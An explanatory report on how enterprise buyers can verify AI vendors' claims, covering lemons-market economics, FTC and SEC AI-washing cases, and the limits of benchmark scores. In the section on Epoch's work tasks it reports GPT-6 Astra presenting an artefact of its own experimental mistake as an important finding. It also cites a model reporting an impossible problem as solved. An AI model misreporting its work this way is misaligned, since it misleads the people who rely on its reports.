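# Can enterprise buyers verify that deployed AI systems perform as claimed?

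## What a buyer has to verify and why it is hard to observe

Companies and public bodies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers, screen job applicants, read medical records and write software. Many of the newer products use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. The buyer usually pays a vendor for access to the model, often over the internet, and learns about the product mainly from that vendor. A vendor claim is any statement by the vendor about what the system is, how well it works or how it will benefit the buyer. Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true without relying on the vendor's word.

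Buyers say they struggle to verify AI vendors' claims. In a survey published by Fortune (2026), a third of enterprise respondents named lack of capacity to research and test new tools as their main obstacle. In another survey, reported by DIGIT, 78% of buyers thought that many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. That survey's author works for a communications agency, which has some interest in vendors worrying about their message. Some claims would be hard to check even for a buyer with plenty of staff.

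### Five kinds of claim

Some AI tools condense an insurance claim file into a one-page summary. The file on a workplace injury, for example, may hold medical records, notes by the adjuster (the employee who assesses the claim), phone transcripts and lawyers' letters. The Australian insurer Suncorp uses such a tool across several departments, according to the trade report *‘Shifting gear’: AI rollout speeds Suncorp claim reviews*. When the data company Verisk (2024) launched a summary feature, it advertised the platform that includes it as up to 90% faster than manual review and up to 95% accurate.

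A vendor of such a tool can make five kinds of claim, and each can be true while the next is false.

1. What the product is. The vendor states that the tool runs on a particular language model and processes every page of the file. A tool can fit that description exactly and still write poor summaries.
2. How accurate it is in general. The vendor tested the tool on a collection of files and found 95% of the statements in its summaries correct. Those may be clean, typed files, while the buyer's are scans full of house shorthand. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, list scanning errors, uneven record-keeping between healthcare systems and company-specific terms among the obstacles.
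3. How accurate it is on the buyer's own work. A trial on the insurer's files in March goes well. In June the vendor moves to a cheaper model, or a flood brings in a type of file that the trial did not include.
4. Whether it stays that way. The summaries remain as good as they were in the trial, but the adjusters, who answer for the payment decisions, go on reading the whole file anyway. The tool saves nothing.
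5. Whether it improves the business. The insurer settles files faster or more cheaply than it would have done without the tool.

The business result comes last, and it mixes the tool's effect with everything else that changed in the meantime. An insurer might still reasonably care only about that result and try to measure it directly, and some tools would pass that test despite a false product description. Even experienced organisations skip this measurement. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading US law firm whose lawyers piloted a legal assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous measures of productivity or profit.

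### What counts as an error

Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, the correct answer against which someone judges an output. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong by a stated standard, and it depends heavily on that standard. If 95% of individual statements are right, each summary contains 20 statements, and errors are independent, then only about 36% of summaries (0.95²⁰) contain no error. The vendor can honestly report 95% accuracy even though an adjuster will find an error in most summaries.

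Errors also come in two kinds. Suppose the tool flags files in which the injured person has hired a lawyer. A false positive is a flag on a file with no lawyer, and a false negative is a missing flag on a file with one. If 50 files in 1,000 involve a lawyer, a tool that never flags anything is 95% accurate but misses every file the insurer wanted to find.

In a summary, an invented statement is a kind of false positive and an omission is a kind of false negative. A reader can check an invented statement against the source file, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. The balance between the two errors varies from system to system. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI summaries of hospital records, cites a review in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 inventions across 147 summaries. It also cites a review of emergency department summaries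 by the older model GPT-4, in which 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had inventions.

The number of omissions found may also depend on how thoroughly reviewers search. The 46 omissions come to about one for every three summaries. Lin and colleagues built a program that searches the record for important facts missing from the summary, and two doctors reviewed its top candidates for 25 hospital stays. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. The summaries were of a different type and an omission needed only one doctor's confirmation, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of a more thorough search. Still, a reviewer without such a program would have to reread the whole record to know what was missing. An omission in a fluent summary is a typical silent failure, meaning a wrong, missing or degraded output that raises no alarm and looks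 like normal operation.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

Bugs in ordinary software are often easier to detect. A payroll program normally gives the same result for the same input, a clerk can work out the right result by hand, and many faults show up as a crash or a total that does not add up.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely piece. The output should then repeat exactly, but often it does not. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature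 zero for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models.

Outputs can differ in wording without differing in quality. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, each with a success rate near 96%. But *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, cites evidence that accuracy can move by a few points between runs at fixed settings. This variation means that one good demonstration proves little, but it is probably the easiest difference from ordinary software for a buyer to accept, because it averages out over many files.

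Plausible errors are worse because a wrong injury date in well-written text looks just like a correct one. Lieberthal and colleagues made their system choose from fixed categories and cite evidence for every entry, but they still warn that such controls cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect extractions".

Often nobody has the right answer to check a system's output against. Lieberthal and colleagues had known facts to use because they worked with synthetic patients and files. Real files come without an answer key, and experts who try to write one disagree. In a study by Lin and colleagues, two doctors independently judged whether a hospital summary reflected each of 300 sentences from the records. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Predictions can be checked only once the outcome is known. If an insurer's tool estimates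 the final cost of an injury, the insurer learns the actual cost when the file closes, perhaps years later.

A vendor that hosts its product can replace the model, or the hidden instructions that steer it, without touching the buyer's computers. Vendors of ordinary online software also push updates this way, but they can describe a new button in a release note. A new model may slightly change every summary the system writes, and nobody can list the differences in advance. Ho and colleagues note that US government guidance from April 2025 recommends that federal agencies monitor AI systems for such changes.

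### When only the seller knows the quality

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a market knows more than the other. The classic analysis is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price, *p*. Owners sell only if their car is worth less than *p* to them, so the average car on offer has a quality of at most *p*/2. Buyers value that average car at no more than three quarters of *p*, so they will not pay *p*. This holds at every price, so no car sells. Akerlof therefore counts lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose.

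This picture only partly fits AI vendors. The owner of a good used car keeps it, but a software vendor can serve another customer at fairly low cost, so good products need not disappear from the market. The more likely harm is that vendors choose to build worse products. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two competing vendors. All their customers notice price and speed, but only some can use a truthful certificate of reliability. For a certain range of costs, both vendors choose the unreliable product, although customers and vendors together would be better off if one vendor built the reliable one. This result is theoretical, and how often real markets fall into that range is an open question.

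The lemons argument's assumption that the seller knows the product's quality may also hold only partly for AI vendors. A vendor knows which model it runs and what its own tests showed. It may have no better idea than the insurer of how the tool will do on the insurer's files, and it probably knows less about what the tool will do for the insurer's business. Akerlof notes in passing that if both sides share the same uncertain estimate, trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality. Some buyers end up with bad tools, but the market does not collapse. The lemons argument therefore applies most strongly to claims about what the product is, how it did in the vendor's tests, and whether the vendor has since changed it.

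In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a lemons market with 330 online participants. In each of 30 rounds, a participant judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review, or delegated the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system. Every good system had a high label, but so did a third of the bad ones, which tested well but generalised poorly, so a high label did not guarantee accuracy on the buyer's own work. When six of the ten systems were bad, picking one with a high label raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%. When nine were bad, it raised the chance from 10% to only 25%.

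Participants used the labels well enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But even the group that could see exactly which system was good handed over only about 58% of decisions to a system that was right nine times in ten. All participants also learned after every round whether the answer was correct, which an insurer seldom finds out.

### When quality stays hidden after use

The buyer of a used car eventually learns its quality, but buyers of some other goods may never do so. Economists had already distinguished search goods, which a customer can inspect before buying, from experience goods, which reveal their quality in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes and wine as respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the customer may be unable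 to judge even after use. Repairs are the typical case, because a car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

An AI product usually has qualities of all these types. Price, speed and the look of the interface are search qualities. A meeting transcript is largely an experience good for someone who attended, and so is a drafted email. Code falls between an experience good and a credence good, since it may run well for months and fail only in rare cases. The claims summary is mostly a credence good for the adjuster who reads it instead of the file. So is a tool that screens job applicants, because the employer never sees how the rejected ones would have performed.

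Under the strict definition in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the seller of a credence good knows better than the customer what the customer needs. The insurer doesn't fit that part of the definition, because it knows it needs a correct summary, but it does have the same difficulty telling afterwards whether it got one. The review also shows that such markets can work honestly under certain conditions. One condition is that either the customer can verify what the seller provided or the seller is liable when the service proves inadequate. A car owner uses the first safeguard by asking the mechanic for the old part.

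### Where the argument weakens

Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. An insurer that subscribes to an AI system monthly can likewise cancel, and a vendor with a few large customers has a lot to lose if one of them does.

Scale also makes quality easier to verify. Unlike someone buying a single used car, an insurer runs the same tool on thousands of files and can pay experts to establish the ground truth for a sample of them. The tool's summaries are therefore much less of a credence good to an insurer that has rechecked a few hundred than to an adjuster reading one. Quality is hidden here mainly because finding the right answer costs money, and a large buyer can spread that cost over many files.

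Repeated use teaches buyers little about a system's quality unless someone checks its outputs against the correct answers. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked people to estimate the number of dots in each of 16 images with help from an algorithm that consistently guessed too low. Explaining how the algorithm worked made participants follow it less but did not improve their estimates. Their estimates improved when they saw the true number after each round. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that people in this setting could not verify the algorithm's quality.

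Reputation has a similar weakness. It depends on many customers using the same product and being able to judge it, but in the survey that Fortune published, 69% of the tools respondents named came up only once. A vendor may also have earned its reputation with a model it has since replaced. Switching is easy for a general writing assistant, whose users can compare two drafts side by side. It is much harder for a summary tool that is integrated with the insurer's claims system and whose format staff are used to. Staff are also least likely to notice errors in that tool.

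## How vendors' marketing claims compare with tested performance

A buyer who can't judge a product's quality is easy to mislead. Exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what the AI can do is usually called "AI washing." Outside researchers have caught some exaggerations by testing products, such as legal research tools. Government agencies can also demand a vendor's internal records. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive selling, including sales to small businesses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Most of their AI cases end in settlements, without a court testing the agency's account.

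### An accuracy figure from the wrong test

Workado offered a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

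The students had also tested the model on several kinds of text and published the results. Workado took its 98.3% from the results on academic text. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items. The results were public, but a customer had to know which model the detector used to find them. A vendor that quotes a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of test tasks, likewise asks buyers to assume that the system will perform similarly on their own material.

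When the FTC announced the case, it gave the detector's accuracy as 53%, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53% is the share of AI texts caught, not the share of all texts classified correctly, which the students put at 74.5%. If half the test items were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), whereas a coin toss would clear only half. That is still far from what Workado advertised, though a publisher would care more about the missed AI text and a student accused of cheating more about the rate of false accusations.

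The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025 and imposed no fine. Workado must email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four annual compliance reports. The order also bars the company from advertising accuracy without adequate evidence, and each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

### The evidence a seller must hold

The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it at the time. To prove a lack of substantiation, the agency doesn't have to show that the product performs badly. A seller who advertises 98% accuracy implies that it has good reason to believe the figure. If it has none, the advertisement is deceptive, even if a later test finds 98% accuracy.

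The evidence must also fit the claim. Workado's accuracy figure came from a test, but the test covered academic text and a model trained on ChatGPT's writing. Workado advertised the same accuracy on writing by Claude, Bard and GPT-4, to customers who mostly wanted to check marketing copy. It could have truthfully advertised 98.3% accuracy on research abstracts, but that claim would have interested few of these customers.

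The order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes a claim and to keep that evidence. The phrase doesn't specify how many cases a test must include or who must run it. A buyer can apply the same idea by asking a vendor which test supports a figure, what material the test used, and whether the vendor ran it before publishing the figure. The vendor may refuse to answer, since only the FTC can enforce the federal law against deceptive selling. A misled buyer has to rely on state law or the contract.

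### Human workers behind the automation

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In filings from October 2022 to May 2023, it told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. It also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without "intervention". The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains that this rate counted intervention only by the restaurant's own staff. Presto's first in-house software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India then entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

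Presto's managers knew about the problem. One warned colleagues in October 2022 against mentioning an automation rate to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. Another objected three months later that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Late in 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto corrected its statements and disclosed that its in-house system averaged only 85% even by the restaurant-staff measure. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, considering its cooperation and poor finances.

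Until September 2022, every system Presto installed ran on another company's technology. Presto published that supplier's completion rates of 95% to 99% without verifying them independently. A vendor that resells another company's AI can, like its own customers, be relying on performance claims it hasn't verified.

When hidden workers type the orders, a restaurant is buying the services of a call centre, whose costs depend on wages and hiring. It might not mind, as long as the orders are right and its own staff are free to do other work. An accuracy test before purchase would not have exposed this arrangement, and the workers would probably have helped Presto pass it. One executive wrote in January 2022 that with people involved accuracy was "not a major concern". To discover the workers, a restaurant would have had to ask who handles an order between the microphone and the till, and then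 check the answer.

The Justice Department describes a similar arrangement at Nate, whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly made purchases by hand. The founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly restricted access to an internal display of the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. When prosecutors charged Saniger with defrauding investors, Fortune (2025) noted that The Information had reported on the human labour in 2022.

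The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* contrasts these criminal charges with Presto's settlement only four months earlier, which rested on negligence. It attributes the difference to prosecutors' growing confidence in AI cases. The alleged concealment probably mattered too, since fraud requires intent. In both cases the authorities acted for the companies' investors, not their customers.

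### A capability the product did not have

In 2023 CMG Media Corporation, which trades as Cox Media Group, began selling small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. It claimed that AI could identify likely customers from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that the service used no voice data and that CMG was reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup. CMG had also promised to target people near each business, but the lists covered the whole country and only a fraction of the people on them lived nearby.

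Some customers were sceptical and asked how the service worked. CMG had coached its staff to name Amazon, Google and Samsung among 570 data sources, and to point out that almost every app asks for access to the microphone. The remark about microphones is roughly true, but it isn't evidence that CMG received any recordings. These customers got a more detailed version of the same claim from the salespeople. They might have learned more by checking where a sample of the people on their list lived.

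The complaint doesn't explain how the FTC found out what the service actually did, though CMG had advertised the service openly. The FTC announced the settlement in May 2026 and made it final in August. CMG agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller companies involved in the service will pay $25,000 each. The money will go to CMG's customers, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Promises to replace staff and make money

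Air AI sold software that was meant to hold phone calls of up to 40 minutes and do the entire job of a full-time sales agent, with no training or management. A package of software and business coaching cost $15,000 to $30,000. A licence to resell the software cost $25,000 to $100,000, and Air AI suggested that a single large client could bring in a million dollars a month.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes software that often could not place a call to a business, book an appointment or take down an email address. One licence holder spent months building an agent to answer questions about a construction company's floor plans. The agent read out parts of the script it was not supposed to say, hung up on people and made up answers to questions he had not prepared for. He decided he could not show it to the company.

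This case is close to what the industry calls agent washing, which is selling a chatbot or a scripted program as an AI agent. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, such as taking a call, checking a calendar and booking a meeting. Air AI's customers had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask, which is most of the work that an agent should save. In early August 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) suggested that the FTC might next target claims about agents or productivity, and the agency sued Air AI later that month. Genuine agents exist, but a buyer can't identify them from the vendor's label alone. In a demonstration, a buyer can ask questions that the vendor has not seen and watch whether the system finishes the task.

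Air AI's customers could see for themselves that the product failed, but only after paying. A money-back guarantee was supposed to cover that risk, and the sales staff stressed it whenever a customer hesitated, but the company rarely honoured it. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company had run out of cash, while it went on selling licences.

The FTC estimated that Air AI's customers had paid roughly $19 million. It agreed to an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because Air AI and its operators could not pay. They will pay $50,000, and the settlement bans them from selling business opportunities.

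### A hallucination rate that was hard to interpret

Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarises patient records. It advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (invented statements) below 0.001%. According to the law-firm blog Privacy World (2024), the Texas attorney general alleged that such claims were deceptive, and the two sides settled in September 2024.

A hospital needs to know whether Pieces was counting errors per summary or per statement to interpret the figure. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day, with 20 statements in each, would see a severe error about once every 100 days if the rate is one per 100,000 summaries, but once every five days if it is one per 100,000 statements.

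The word "severe" also matters, because someone has to decide which errors are severe, and they might include a wrong dose but not a wrong appointment date. Omissions don't count as hallucinations.

The figure also depends on when Pieces counted errors. According to Healthcare Dive, the company sends summaries its system flags as doubtful to a physician, who assesses and corrects severe hallucinations. A rate measured after that review describes the software and the physician together, while one based only on flagged summaries omits errors in the summaries the system did not flag.

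To support a claim of one severe error in 100,000 items, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent items without finding any. If they find none in *n* items, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Pieces Technologies (2023) had earlier announced a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, a limit 100 times higher than one in 100,000. The software may have improved, or the company may have changed how it counted, but readers can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

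Published research doesn't settle the matter either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%. Those rates are far above Pieces' figure, but severe hallucinations could be rare even when the overall rate is high. Only two of the studies tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it.

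The settlement included no fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The Workado case was based on published test results, but the Texas dispute ended without a published rate that both sides accept.

### Enforcement in late 2026

DLA Piper counted the FTC's case against Air AI as the agency's twelfth AI-washing case since 2024. The FTC has kept bringing such cases under its current leadership, including the one it settled with CMG, but in December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The order had barred Rytr from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC decided that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

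The Rytr case concerned the risk that customers might use a working tool to post fake reviews. Nobody had accused Rytr of overstating the tool's accuracy, so the reversal of the case is weak evidence that the FTC has become more tolerant of false performance claims.

Still, the argument about innovation could extend to such claims. A small vendor with a new product may not have much money for testing, and the product may change before a thorough test is finished. If vendors fear penalties for every imprecise number, they may publish no numbers, and buyers would know even less. This seems a fair objection to requiring a large trial for every claim, but it does little to excuse Workado, which only had to read the rest of the students' results. A vendor with thin evidence can also make a narrower claim. The FTC argues that misleading claims hurt legitimate providers, which is close to Akerlof's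 point about honest sellers in a market for lemons.

For a business that has already bought a bad product, enforcement usually comes too late. The table covers the four federal settlements.

| Vendor | Period of the claims | First public action | Money paid by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | November 2021 to May 2023 | January 2025 | None |
| Workado | November 2022 to June 2024 | April 2025 | None |
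| CMG | 2023 to mid-2024 | May 2026 | $880,000 |
| Air AI | From February 2023 | August 2025 | $50,000 |

Three of the four vendors had stopped making the claims before an agency acted publicly. The investigations may be part of the reason, since Presto corrected its filings after learning it was under investigation. But a customer who signed in the first months would have waited two years or more for an official warning. Only the CMG case returned a substantial sum to customers.

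A dozen cases cover only a small part of the market, and agencies have good reason to pick the most blatant ones, so the cases can't show how common overclaiming is. They also seldom involve the claim an enterprise buyer is most likely to encounter, which is an honest test result on material that differs from the buyer's own. Fear of an investigation may make other vendors more careful, but none of these cases measures that effect.

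## What benchmark scores tell a buyer

Vendors often support a claim with a score on a benchmark, a set of test tasks used mainly to compare AI models. An insurer shopping for a tool that summarises claim files might hear that the tool runs on GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. That score can be genuine and still have little bearing on how well the tool summarises claim files.

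### How testers produce a score

The testers' choice of tasks affects which model wins a benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a software company and a law firm could reasonably draw different conclusions from the ranking.

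The prompt, the text that presents each task to the model, also affects the model's answers. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a test in which 15 models answered 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. The format strongly affected which questions a model got wrong. Results from a single format measured the difficulty of individual questions with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging all 32 formats raised this to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

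The testers also decide what software to put around the model. OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to the software company MindStudio, an adapter around the model helped by preserving its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. Using an adapter is fair if the customer's product has one too, but it makes the score harder to compare with those of the older models.

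The time and money a model uses per task also matter. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, leads an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A vendor that charges a few dollars per claim file can't afford to run the model that way.

Testers also choose how many tries to allow. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and its tries are independent. It will get at least one of four tries right 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴), but all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Researchers write the first measure as pass@4 and the second as pass⁴, a difference that is easy to miss on a chart.

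A single run can also hide differences between models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the confidence intervals (the ranges of true scores compatible with the results) for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped after one run. When the test was repeated, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs.

Finally, the scoring rule turns outputs into a number. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a person or another model has to mark longer work against a checklist. A report that meets 13 of 20 requirements scores 65% if the rule gives partial credit and zero if it does not.

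Many headline figures combine several benchmarks into an index, which adds more choices. GPT-6 Astra beat the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an average-like scale from the research group Epoch AI. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra trailed by 164 to 167 on the software part. The version of an index can also matter. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French review site Le Recul, reports that many comparisons gave Fable a lead of 66 to 61 using an outdated version of a different index. On the current version, the two models tied at 53.

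### Leaked questions, chosen results and tests that are too easy

A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. The model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out, and Ho and colleagues warn that it may do poorly in real use. Developers can also train a model on material that closely resembles a benchmark without copying any questions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to preparing a student for the SAT.

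Testing a model on newer material is one way to look for such effects. Epoch's researchers had models play the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and then its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the models clearly weren't relying only on memorised strategies.

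Another safeguard is to test systems on private material. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten programming tasks drawn from unpublished business code that the company licensed. The best listed system, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code tool, solved 38.8%. That is low for a leading model, but the tasks may simply be hard, and there are only ten of them.

Vendors also choose which results to advertise. OpenAI's announcement opens with three scores of 98% or more and describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering, among other fields. Lee's figures contradict that description, but a vendor can often find a benchmark that supports its claim. MindStudio reports that Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8% on Terminal Bench 4.0, which involves long technical tasks. If two equally good models took 20 benchmarks, each would win about ten by chance, and each vendor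 could advertise only its wins.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on a security test reached the limit of what those tests can measure. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because models already scored above 90% on popular older ones. Near the top of the scale, buyers learn more by comparing error rates. A move from 98% to 99% halves the errors, if the answer key is accurate enough to measure so small a difference.

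Some benchmarks are unsound. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight and judged one "Verified" and three "Flawed". The other four came with too little information for a verdict.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models can answer easy questions every time. The researchers work at Google, which sells models itself. Typical tasks are counting the mugs in a photo that aren't steaming, or naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers wrote new questions to avoid leaks and published only about a fifth of the prompts.

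In a test of 18 models, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every family of related prompts. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and variations, they succeeded in an average of 85.8% of families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Special fragility isn't needed to explain the result, but a buyer who reads "97%" and expects dependable answers will still be disappointed.

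The failure rate doesn't carry over to ordinary office work, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to look absurd. Visual tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on them than on text. This weakness therefore matters less to an insurer with typed files than to one with many photographs and diagrams.

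### Twenty steps in a row

Consistency matters even more when a system must complete several steps by itself. Suppose an AI agent handles an insurance claim in 20 steps, such as finding the policy and checking the date of injury. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes about 82% of claims without an error (0.99²⁰). At 98% per step, it completes about 67% without an error. To complete 99% of claims without an error, it could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

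Errors often aren't independent. The agent might handle typed files perfectly and fail at every step on handwritten ones. If 1% of files are handwritten, average reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of files go through without errors. At the other extreme, if no file ever has more than one error, twenty steps with a 1% error rate each leave 80% of files without errors. The 82% expected from independent errors is therefore close to the worst case for 99% average reliability per step.

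When an agent's errors cluster on certain kinds of input, a second run may repeat the same error, so agreement between two runs is weak evidence that the answer is correct. If the errors cluster on handwritten files, an insurer that receives mostly such files would also see a failure rate far above the average.

Errors can also depend on each other because each step builds on the last. If the agent picks the wrong policy at step 3, most later steps will be wrong too. If the 99% applies to steps that start from correct information, 82% of runs will still be flawless, but a failed run may contain many errors instead of one. Checks along the way can help, since the agent may detect that the name on the policy doesn't match and go back.

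### Two models that tied on an index

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. Epoch judged the submissions by the requirements it sets for employees' work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission.

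GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities, a failure that a buyer could easily miss.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

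Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without reference to human workers. In the October round, models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

With around a dozen tasks and one attempt at each, luck could account for some of the 17 points. Epoch also has its own house style, which another employer might not care about. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, so the averages leave out some work that AI can already do. The results are still good evidence that a tie on an index can hide a difference on one organisation's work that is large enough for an employer to notice.

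### From the model to the product

The insurer is buying a product in which the vendor has added instructions to a model, along with software that splits long files into pieces and perhaps a search function. These additions can make the product better than the model alone, for example by finding the page that supports each statement, or worse, if the software drops pages. Kelly and colleagues used single questions without such additions so that their results would reflect the model. Specific Labs tested each model with a particular coding tool, which is closer to what a customer uses.

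A benchmark may also measure a substitute for the job. Ho and colleagues give the example of using a bar exam to measure legal reasoning. They add that fixed test questions don't capture how people interact with a system, or how its inputs change over time. A benchmark of only solvable problems would also miss the failure raised in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, where a model reports such a problem as solved.

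### What a buyer may infer

Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks are standardised, reproducible and easy to run at scale, and a buyer can read published scores for free. Testing models on real work takes far more effort, even for a specialist group like Epoch.

Benchmark scores are most useful for ruling out weak models. The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart answered between 18.6% and 92.4% of families consistently. An insurer could reasonably drop the models at the bottom of such a list before paying for any tests, unless a vendor has adapted one for claims work. A large lead on tasks similar to the buyer's own is also a good reason to shortlist a model.

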